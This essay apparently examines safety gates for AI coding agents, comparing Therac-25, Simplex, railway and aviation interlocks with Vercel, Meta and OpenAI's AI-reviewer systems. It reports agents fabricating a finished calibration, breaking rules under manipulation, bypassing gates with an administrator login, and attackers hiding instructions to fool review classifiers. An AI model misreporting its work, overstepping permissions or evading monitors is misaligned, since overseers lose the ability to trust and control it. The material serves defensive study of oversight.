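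The estimates themselves are also uncertain. People who see the complex channel fail may doubt that anyone understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the simple channel too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extended the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

Finally, a gate can work perfectly and still check the wrong thing. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device measured low fuel levels, but the plane's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false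 alarms. They think a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because that is closer to what keeps the plane safe. By the same reasoning, a rule that no merge may delete customer data without a backup is a better safety gate than a rule about code style, even if both work flawlessly.

### Controllers that engineers do not trust

Control engineers have long built systems on the assumption that the main controller may be wrong. Their best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), has three parts:

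- a high-performance controller, which does the work but has no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simple and can keep the system out of danger;
- a monitor, which decides which of them is in charge.

When the system approaches the edge of the region that engineers have shown to be safe, the monitor hands control to the safe controller. Engineers originally wanted this design so they could test new controllers on critical systems and update software while it was running.

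Adding copies of the main controller would not give the same protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant controllers can share design faults, which are common in learned components. A simple backup that works differently is less likely to share them.

Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026) traces it from a 2001 paper by Sha to recent work on flight control and spacecraft. Civil aviation has gone a long way toward accepting the principle. Guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite suggest that a system needing Level A assurance, the strictest level, can consist of a main channel built to Level C and a monitor built to Level A, so that most of the burden of proof falls on the monitor.

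Engineers now also apply the pattern to learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because testing and verification before release cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers expected. The monitor enforces limits derived from that testing and verification.

As a design, Simplex is probably a closer precedent for gates around coding agents than the Therac-25 is. It is built around a controller that nobody trusts, whereas AECL trusted its program and designed the machine on that basis. The Simplex monitor can also be software, and engineers already use the design with neural networks.

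The analogy has limits, however. A Simplex monitor usually guards a physical process with measurable quantities, such as speed and altitude. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for agents' changes to cloud infrastructure. It notes that these changes are discrete and that the mistake may lie in what a change means. The gate enforces the approval procedure strictly, but the judgement about meaning remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies the same separation to LLM advice for industrial plants, and states that it does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

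A merge gate is simpler than a Simplex monitor in one respect, because it does not need a second controller that can take over. If the gate rejects a change, the existing code keeps running. This makes it more like the shutdown systems at Sizewell B. But rejection is not always safe, because the rejected change might have fixed a security hole that attackers were already using.

The Therac-25 still contributes something that a design pattern cannot, which is a case where engineers removed the independent layer and people died.

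### Fixed rules around AI agents

Until recently there was little evidence on how fixed rules perform around LLM agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% gave the agent no explicit rules. Another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

They then examined three benchmarks with specific requirements and found that ordinary program code, which they call a symbolic guardrail, could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). All but five of these needed only simple mechanisms, usually a check on a request before the system carries it out. For example, the system can compare the customer's identity with the name on the booking before cancelling a ticket.

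Finally, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the guardrails. The agents had the full rules in their instructions both times.

| Task and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
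| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

On medical tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, the violation rate without guardrails was 62%. With guardrails the rate was always zero, but only because Hong and colleagues defined a violation as an action the guardrails would block. The rates without guardrails are more informative because they measure how often an agent breaks a rule it has been told to follow. Both models are older than the ones companies now use, and the fall from 52% to 20% suggests that newer models break fewer rules, but a company that cannot tolerate any violations would still want the check.

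Laboratories have gone further and enforced limits on real equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. One of its principles is never to rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. If the equipment's control software does not enforce a limit, the developers of the agent's tools should.

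*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma et al., 2026) measured the difference this makes at the same facility. Its agent analyses X-ray data and can also move motors. Before any motor command goes out, server code checks the position limits, limit switches, size of move, speed and duration. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios meant to provoke unsafe commands and ran each on four models with a simulated motor controller. When the rules existed only as instructions in the prompt, 15 of 200 trials produced an unsafe command, but when the rules were in code, none did. Of the 15 unsafe commands, nine were excessively large moves, four had out-of-range targets, and only one came from an instruction planted to mislead the model.

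The same system also blocks false reports. Models sometimes described a finished calibration, including file sizes, when no command had run. A guard now withholds any response that contains a command if nothing ran. The equivalent in a code pipeline is to read test results from the test system, never from the agent's summary.

The closest laboratory parallel to a merge gate is a filter that Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own programs to control an experiment with trapped ions. Each program goes through these steps:

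1. A syntax check rejects programs that contain forbidden constructs, such as commands to the host computer.
2. A simulator runs the program on a separate machine and records every operation it would perform on the hardware.
3. The filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything is within limits, the filter issues a single-use token for that exact request. Nothing reaches the hardware without one.
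5. If the program uses a device that has no limits on file, or the simulator cannot reach a definite result, the filter blocks the request and refers it to a person.

Some equipment is off limits to the agent. The filter blocks every command to operate the oxygen doser, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

Wang and colleagues attacked their own filter with 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* that the attackers could evade the syntax check. The simulator assumes that every measurement of light from the ions returns zero, so it cannot check what a program does after any other result. Approvals also stay valid after an operator tightens a limit, until the operator cancels them by hand. The rule about voltages is simple, but the parser and simulator that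 apply it are not, and Littlewood and Rushby's pB has to cover all three.

Penkov and colleagues avoided much of this machinery. Their agent writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with layers about a nanometre thick. The machine's control application checks every command against the agent's permissions and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to a human operator's panel. A separate controller runs the vacuum and gas systems, and the workstation cannot command it. Nobody has deliberately tried to break these protections.

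The interlocks protect the machine but do not ensure a good mirror. With the calibration it was given, the agent missed the target spacing between layers by 20%, and after two rounds of feedback the error was 0.79%. The agent could not edit the measurements used to score it, whereas coding agents often write some of the tests for their own changes.

### Rules that a code pipeline can enforce

A pipeline could apply at least these rules without a trained model:

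| Rule | What the gate checks |
|---|---|
| Only tested code merges | The required tests passed on the exact revision, and the test system itself reported the result |
| Agents do not approve changes | The approval comes from an account that no agent can log in to |
| Agents do not loosen the gates | The change leaves test settings, the owners file and deployment scripts alone, or a named person has approved it |
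| Data deletion waits for a backup | The database change drops no table or column, or a recent backup exists |
| Secrets stay out of the code | No added text matches the format of a password or access key |
| New packages come from a known list | Every added package and version is on the list |
| Release follows a trial | The change has run in staging for a set time without exceeding an error limit |

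GitHub already offers several of these as settings. Most of them check a single request, like the simple guardrails in Hong and colleagues' study. The rule about trials also depends on the order of events.

Rules can also apply earlier, while the agent is running commands. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in a test covering 25 types of vulnerability, and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code. A rule can also respond by having an LLM examine its own action, which would make that rule a learned gate.

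A rule that stops 90% of unsafe actions is imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, even though it contains no trained model. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, Willison argues that even 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. He would instead remove a capability, usually the agent's ability to send data out, because that is usually the easiest to remove. A list of forbidden commands is likely to miss something. A pipeline in which the agent has no password for the live database has far fewer ways to fail, so it is more believable that such a pipeline is perfect. The trapped-ion laboratory took the same approach with its oven.

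### Are fixed rules too brittle?

Critics say fixed rules block good work and miss bad work that the rule writers did not foresee. The evidence so far on the first objection is fairly encouraging. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents completed more tasks with guardrails than without them in all four comparisons. Hong and colleagues think this is because a blocked agent receives an error message that explains the problem, and can then try a safer approach. Penkov and colleagues report that the trapped-ion filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in its control set.

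These results are weaker than they look. Neither airline improvement was statistically significant. On medical records, the gain falls to three percentage points when measured against the benchmark's original general-purpose tools, and that gain is not significant either. Error messages may also help an agent find a gap in the rule instead of a safe alternative, and completion rates would not show this.

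The trapped-ion filter also restricts what the agent can do. Automatic approval is reliable only for programs that do not react to their own measurements as they run, so the agent mostly avoids writing programs that do. This did not matter for calibration, but it would for other experiments.

False alarms can themselves be dangerous. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which were real, but its designers had considered such rates impossible, so it treated them as a data fault and triggered a reset. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, the monitor followed its rule correctly, but the rule was a poor test for the fault it was meant to detect.

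A false alarm at a merge gate usually just delays the merge, but during an outage it could do much more harm by blocking the repair. Teams therefore want a way to override the gate in an emergency, but an agent may be able to use it too. A sensible compromise is to require credentials that no agent holds for the override, and to reserve blocking rules for damage far worse than a delayed merge.

Rules are also harder to write for agents with broad tasks. Hong and colleagues classify Claude Code as a general-purpose agent, and none of the 55 benchmarks for such agents set out specific rules that apply across tasks. Their figure of 74% does not carry over to coding, because it comes from narrow jobs such as airline bookings, and they chose benchmarks that had specific rules or wrote the rules themselves. But a merge gate needs rules only for the few actions the team most wants to prevent, not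 for everything the agent might do.

Some harms don't fit any rule, and making a requirement enforceable can weaken it. One airline requirement was not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that every time, but it would also block compensation for a customer who asked for their money back and worded the request differently.

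## The case for AI reviewers and few blocking gates

Some companies that use coding agents heavily now let AI reviewers approve many changes, keep only a few checks that can block a merge, and fix mistakes afterwards. They argue that human review had already become a formality, that most changes carry little risk, and that delaying a change is now worse than having to correct it later. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies describing their own tools, and several of them sell those tools.

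Code review does cause delays. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review across the company's internal projects often ran to hours. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

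The argument comes down to an inequality. Making every change wait for a reviewer is worthwhile only if

p × d × C > W,

where p is the chance that a change contains a fault, d is the share of faults that reviewers catch, C is the average cost of a fault that gets through, and W is the cost of the review and the wait. Suppose one change in 100 has a fault, reviewers catch 30% of faults, and each review costs the equivalent of an hour's work. Review then pays for itself only if a fault costs more than about 330 hours.

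Supporters of fewer gates think p and d are low, and that C has fallen because an agent can write the repair. The dispute is mainly about C. Most faults do little damage, but a few could do enough to dominate the average. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, accepts that agents write more code than anyone can read, but thinks leaving code unread is acceptable only where the stakes are low. Where they are high, Osmani wants automatic checks to cover whatever people do not read.

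### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI has taken the idea furthest. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything, including the tests and release tools. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end. They estimate that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees have used the product, and a few outsiders are testing it.

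An engineer describes a task and Codex opens a pull request. Codex then reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises until they all approve. Human review is optional, and agents often merge their own work. The repository has "minimal blocking merge gates", and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read. Lopopolo adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

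The team still uses fixed rules. Each part of the product has layers in a set order, and linters (programs that check code against written rules) reject code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. Other linters limit file size and enforce some reliability requirements. Codex wrote the linters too. Linters need no human attention, so the team can cut waiting without giving up rules. But most of these rules keep the code orderly and would probably not stop a change that deleted users' data.

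The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they gave the job to background agents whose fixes mostly take less than a minute to review. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this repository's tooling and may not carry over to others without similar investment. The team does not know how well the code's structure will hold up over several years. The account is evidence that a team can build a working product this way, but Lopopolo gives no count of faults, reverts or outages, so readers cannot tell how often the product fails.

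A 2026 article in Every describes another OpenAI team where people still review code. The team is behind a data analysis agent that more than 5,000 employees use, and a person looks at each pull request after an AI reviewer examines it. The article also reports that pull requests to the company's data infrastructure group have grown five- to tenfold in a year, along with reliability problems such as late data and dashboards that fail to load. The people who submitted the changes often cannot help with repairs because they do not fully understand what they shipped. Fixing mistakes may seem easy to them when another team does the work.

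### Vercel's trial

Vercel, a web hosting company, has published the most useful numbers. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Until recently a person had to approve every pull request, and the average wait from ready to merged was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

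Phamous and colleagues call this "theater". But silent approvals are ambiguous, because a reviewer who reads a sound change carefully may also have nothing to say, and five minutes is enough to review a new button colour. Adams and colleagues also note that authors take more care when they know a colleague will read their code, so review can improve a change before the reviewer sees it.

Vercel's replacement is a classifier built on Gemini, Google's LLM. It reads the change with its title and description, quotes evidence from the code, and assigns a risk label. High-risk changes, such as those to payments, security or infrastructure, need a person's approval. Low-risk changes, such as those to styling, documentation or tests, are approved automatically. Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always high-risk, and files with designated code owners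 always need human review.

The company introduced the system in three phases:

1. The classifier labelled every pull request without affecting anything, while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions.
2. It posted its labels and reasons on pull requests, and engineers could mark them as wrong.
3. It began approving low-risk changes. Engineers could still ask for a human review.

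Beforehand, the team had set conditions for ending the trial, including a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%.

None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was later reverted, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed. The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours.

The trial also suggests that a team that stops reading styling changes has more time for changes to its login system, which is a better argument than speed. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though some of that rise may be due to the classifier's warnings, which pointed reviewers to possible problems. The share of high-risk changes that people approved perfunctorily barely moved.

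Human approval did not prevent the one incident that led to a rollback. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person reviewed it and approved it anyway.

### What 671 changes without a revert can show

Vercel let engineers choose which low-risk changes to have reviewed instead of assigning them at random, and the engineers may have chosen those they were less sure about. There were also only two reverts, and if review made no difference, both would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. Phamous and colleagues reasonably conclude only that skipping review made no measurable difference.

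They also give an upper bound of 0.6% on the revert rate for unreviewed changes. This is the top of a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method called the Wilson interval. When there are no reverts in n changes, the bound is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 671 changes this gives 3.84 / 674.84, or 0.57%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 175.

That is good evidence about common faults. If unreviewed changes had needed reverting at the repository's usual rate of 1.7%, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes would have been about one in 100,000.

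The trial provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that one in every 10,000 changes labelled low-risk would destroy customer data. There would be a 94% chance that none of the 671 changes in the trial did so, and the trial would very probably have looked just as good. Vercel merges roughly 230 unreviewed changes a week, so it could expect a disaster about every ten months. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, it would need about 38,000 unreviewed changes without a revert, which would take more than three years.

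A revert rate also gives a broken link the same weight as a lost database, and it leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. The Therac-25's clean record before its first accident was misleading because it also left out unnoticed faults.

### Evidence of risk and evidence of safety

Vercel's classifier labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. An interlock instead requires evidence of safety before it lets anything proceed. The software check that failed at Yakima was more like the classifier, since it let treatment go ahead whenever no fault was on record. A gate that checks only for danger gives the same result whether the danger is absent or undetected.

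Phamous and colleagues reply that they tuned the classifier to over-flag, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review while a miss lets risky code through. The classifier labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a person. The low-risk default therefore applies only when the model returns a valid answer that flags no risk.

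This is a substantial reply, but 7% of data integrity changes and 8% of security changes still get the low-risk label. Many of these may be harmless, such as an edit to a comment. The fixed rule about code owners protects against the rest if someone has listed the right files.

Attackers could also try to fool the classifier by hiding instructions in the code. Vercel strips out invisible characters and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. Phamous and colleagues write that, at worst, a successful attack would get one low-risk change approved automatically. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk.

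Meta's system, RADAR, has a stricter default. A change from an AI agent normally has to pass three layers:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as code subject to financial reporting law, and accept changes only from approved sources. Each standard set of instructions for Meta's main code-editing agent also needs a 60-day record with no production incidents.
- A learned risk score must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for instructions with a strong record.
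- An LLM reviewer must assign every part of the change to a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

Adams and colleagues at Meta report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. A risk score that predicts incidents well would produce a large gap even if the LLM reviewer added nothing. Experts who examined the incidents linked to RADAR's changes apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

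Meta has since loosened the system. It raised one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and one part of the company effectively bypasses the score for agents' changes. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they give only one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,000 changes, so readers cannot tell whether the newly admitted changes were as safe as the earlier ones.

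Other projects are copying the design. In May, PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine learning project, announced plans for its own version. It said it did not aim to lower its standard for merging, and it limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. By November the system was running under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

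### Reviewing an agent's actions

AI reviewers can also replace the permission prompts that interrupt an agent while it works, as Claude Code's automatic mode is meant to do. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it needs approval to go beyond them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave this task to a second Codex agent that only approves or refuses such requests.

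The main argument for AI reviewers and few blocking gates is that strict gates can make people less safe. Some users tire of the prompts and switch to a mode with no sandbox at all. Others approve commands they don't understand, or write exceptions so broad that the gate blocks very little. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. These workarounds are a serious problem for anyone who wants non-learned gates.

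In an illustration based on its own use, OpenAI describes 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have stopped 720 times.

In this example, the sandbox, a non-learned gate, provided most of the containment, and the learned reviewer decided only the exceptions. In OpenAI's own tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of harmful actions attempted by overeager agents, such as irreversible deletions, and 99.3% of those attempted by agents misled by planted instructions. The second figure covers only three types of attack. It falls to 90.2% when all types are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses minor.

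OpenAI does not present its AI reviewer as an interlock. Its *Auto-review* documentation calls the reviewer "not a deterministic security guarantee", and the company's testers found ways to mislead it. The reviewer receives neither the actions taken inside the sandbox nor the agent's hidden reasoning. As a backup, a fixed rule interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

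### How much AI reviewers catch

OpenAI also runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), explains that they trained it to avoid false alarms even at the cost of missing some bugs, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. The value of a comment, in their formula, is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

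This setting makes sense for an adviser but is a poor choice for the only gate, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. For that reason, Vercel tuned its classifier to miss less, accepting more false alarms. A team should retune an advisory reviewer before letting it approve merges.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate measures how useful the comments are, not how many bugs the reviewer misses. In a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. Codex and the reviewer used the same underlying model. The test included only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not measure what both people and the model overlook. The 2025 post also warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

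OpenAI has since given an AI reviewer more power. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises an article in The New Stack, reports that every engineer's pull request now goes through an AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement. Relying on AI reviewers therefore does not require having few gates.

Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached production if it had read every change. The company also has a commercial interest in AI code review. In November 2026 it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

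Catching a third of those bugs would be a real gain, since they had already got past Anthropic's engineers, though about two-thirds would still have reached production. The sample leaves out every bug that a human reviewer caught, so it cannot show how many of those the AI would have missed. The estimate is therefore a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but it only weakly supports removing a human one.

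Supporters answer that no single reviewer has to be that good. Venkat Venkataramani, who leads applied infrastructure engineering at OpenAI, told Every that adding "10 such filters" at different points would eventually produce clean water. If each filter missed half of the dangerous changes and the ten failed independently, about one dangerous change in 1,000 would get through. However, filters built on similar models would probably not fail independently.

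## The case that missing interlocks are only part of the Therac-25 lesson

Supporters and critics of strict gates disagree about how many to keep and of what kind. Leveson and Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, think that question is too narrow. They write that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. Most earlier accounts attributed the Therac-25 accidents only to a software error. If that were the whole explanation, engineers could prevent such accidents only by writing perfect software or by using no software.

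An account that blames only the missing interlocks has a similar weakness, because it suggests that anyone who installs an interlock has learned the lesson. Leveson and Turner list four contributing factors:

- poor management, with no procedure for following up every reported incident;
- overconfidence in the software, and the removal of hardware interlocks;
- software engineering that presumably fell below an acceptable standard;
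- unrealistic risk assessments, and too much confidence in their results.

### Reports that nobody connected

After the first accident, at Marietta in June 1985, the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. He had come close to describing the hazard that killed two patients at Tyler the next year. The Marietta patient sued in November, but AECL did not investigate. Its quality assurance manager later told the FDA that nobody had reported the incident to AECL before March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

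In January 1986 the Yakima clinic wrote to AECL about its patient's burns. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused them and said there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had sent an engineer to investigate the Hamilton injury seven months earlier. After the first accident at Tyler, in March, an AECL engineer reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and the clinic's physicist recalled hearing that AECL knew of no other overdoses. AECL suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent firm found none, and the clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later a second patient received a fatal overdose.

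By then AECL had heard from the clinics about all four earlier injuries. Connecting the injuries might not have revealed the editing fault, which its engineers could not reproduce until Hager explained how. But it would have given AECL reason to warn every clinic and stop treatments.

Regulators had little information either. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. A government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

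Investigators also lacked records. At Marietta the machine's printout was switched off, so there was no paper copy of the treatment data. Leveson and Turner explain that without a log of a program's internal state, nobody can tell whether a sensor, the program or a motor went wrong, and engineers can always blame a brief hardware failure. AECL blamed one at Hamilton. When users asked for a printed audit trail in 1987, AECL answered that the computer had too little memory. The users also worried that nobody independent had evaluated the software. AECL's quality assurance manager said two outside experts had reviewed it, but he could not name them.

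AECL also confused reliability with safety, according to *Medical Devices*. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and some of its code came from earlier machines. Operators had also learned to trust the machine. The operator at Tyler testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. Harmless error messages were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. During the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient.

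### When the code does what someone asked for

Software can be dangerous because it fails to meet its requirements or because the requirements are wrong. In her 2017 retrospective, Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. The Therac-25 is therefore unusual, and Leveson and Turner called it "fairly unique" in 1993 because coding errors played a part.

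If Leveson is right, many gates check the wrong thing. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete inactive accounts, defined as those with no login for a year. The agent writes correct code, the tests pass, and the company deletes the accounts of customers who pay every month but never log in. An AI reviewer might question the definition, while a fixed rule would help only if its author had thought about deletion in general.

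Leveson's article gives no count of accidents to support the claim, which appears to rest on 30 years of investigating accidents and reading reports about them. The distinction between coding errors and missing requirements can also be blurry, and the Therac-25's failure to compare its beam settings with the turntable could count as either. The claim concerns safety-critical systems, whose makers usually test heavily for coding errors. Ordinary web software gets less testing, so coding errors probably cause a larger share of its failures.

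### The submarine programme

Leveson's example of a better approach is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after USS Thresher sank in 1963. Its decision makers may rely only on "Objective Quality Evidence", meaning verifiable statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests. They may not use predicted probabilities, because nobody can verify those. Eccles (2014) lists other elements, including an audit of each ship before sea trials, audits of the facilities that do the work, and a separation of authorities.

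Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the programme's first 54 years, it lost no submarine that SUBSAFE covered. At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so luck cannot explain the difference. But submarines and the way the Navy used them also changed over those decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the rules about evidence.

The SUBSAFE rule conflicts with part of the formal argument for simple gates. Littlewood and Rushby's bound depends on a team's confidence that its gate has no flaw, and nobody can verify that confidence. Under SUBSAFE's rule, the team could cite a proof or a test result, but not the probability that the bound produces.

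Leveson says that in every software accident she has investigated or read about, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning, but her sample leaves out the assessments that no accident contradicted.

### What a software company would do differently

On this view, a company would start with the damage it cannot accept and only then choose its gates. A hazard analysis might go like this:

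1. List the losses, such as the permanent deletion of customer data.
2. Work out which situations could lead to each loss, including those in which every component works as designed.
3. Write a constraint that rules out each situation.
4. Decide how to enforce it. The company could take away an agent's access, add a gate, keep a backup or require a person's decision.

If Bashi AI had analyzed how an unapproved change could reach customers, it would probably have found that agents could bypass the gates with the administrator's login.

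Leveson also recommends making it easy to reach a safe state and hard to reach a dangerous one. In a pipeline, this means anyone should be able to stop a release, while switching off a gate should take far more effort than it did at Bashi AI.

Incident reporting would have to cover near misses, and somebody would have to compare them. Memory is no longer the obstacle that AECL described. Leveson thinks the difficulty now is spotting a growing risk in large amounts of data. Coding agents can produce very long logs that still omit important facts, such as who decided to accept a change.

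Outside review is the third element. After the accidents, the physicist Rawlinson suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before clinics used it. The equivalent for a pipeline is to have people who did not build it and do not depend on its speed review its gates and credentials. Users can also help. Users of the Therac-25 found its faults and pressed AECL to fix them. At a meeting in March 1987, users, regulators and the manufacturer agreed on a course of action in one day.

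### Railways put their interlocks into software

Railways have replaced physical protection with software without a series of disasters, which suggests that doing so is not always a mistake. An interlocking is the equipment that stops a signaller from setting routes on which trains could collide. Engineers first built interlockings from levers, then from relays, and now often use computers. The British rail regulator describes this shift and notes that signalling has kept the principle of failing to a safe condition (ORR, 2025).

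Solid State Interlocking, a British railway design, first controlled conventional signals in September 1985, three months after the Therac-25 accident at Marietta. Three processors perform every safety-critical function separately and vote on the result. About 600 of these interlockings are still in service, according to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025).

Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated how long such equipment had run. Four kinds of computer-based interlocking and one kind of train-borne unit came to 710 million hours, or about 81,000 years, with no reported accident due to an unsafe failure. To get a rate from zero accidents, Short assumed that there had been one:

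1 / 710,000,000 hours ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

This upper bound is fairly weak, because equipment with exactly that rate would have had no accidents 37% of the time. A 95% confidence bound would be about three times as high.

Even so, the record does not show that the equipment meets its official target. The strictest railway safety level allows 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour, and most unsafe failures cause no accident. British trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous ways about 500 times for each resulting accident. Short therefore assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, at least ten times the target. Data on more equipment might close the gap. Short also has an interest in the answer, since Rail Engineer names a Roger Short as chair of the working group for Solid State Interlocking.

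Software signalling has had dangerous failures. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023), from Britain's rail accident investigators, describes one on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017. After an automatic restart, one fault stopped a signalling computer from loading the temporary speed limits and also made the display of what it had loaded wrong. Four trains ran without the limits, and one approached a level crossing far too fast. The design documents had not clearly defined how to ensure that the display was correct, and neither the railway nor its independent safety assessor noticed this. Developers on a related project had already made changes that dealt with the weakness, but nobody applied them to the Cambrian line.

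Hardware safeguards can fail too. In 1988 a loose wire left from resignalling work made a signal near Clapham Junction show the wrong colour, and 35 people died in the resulting collision.

### Aircraft, with and without a second opinion

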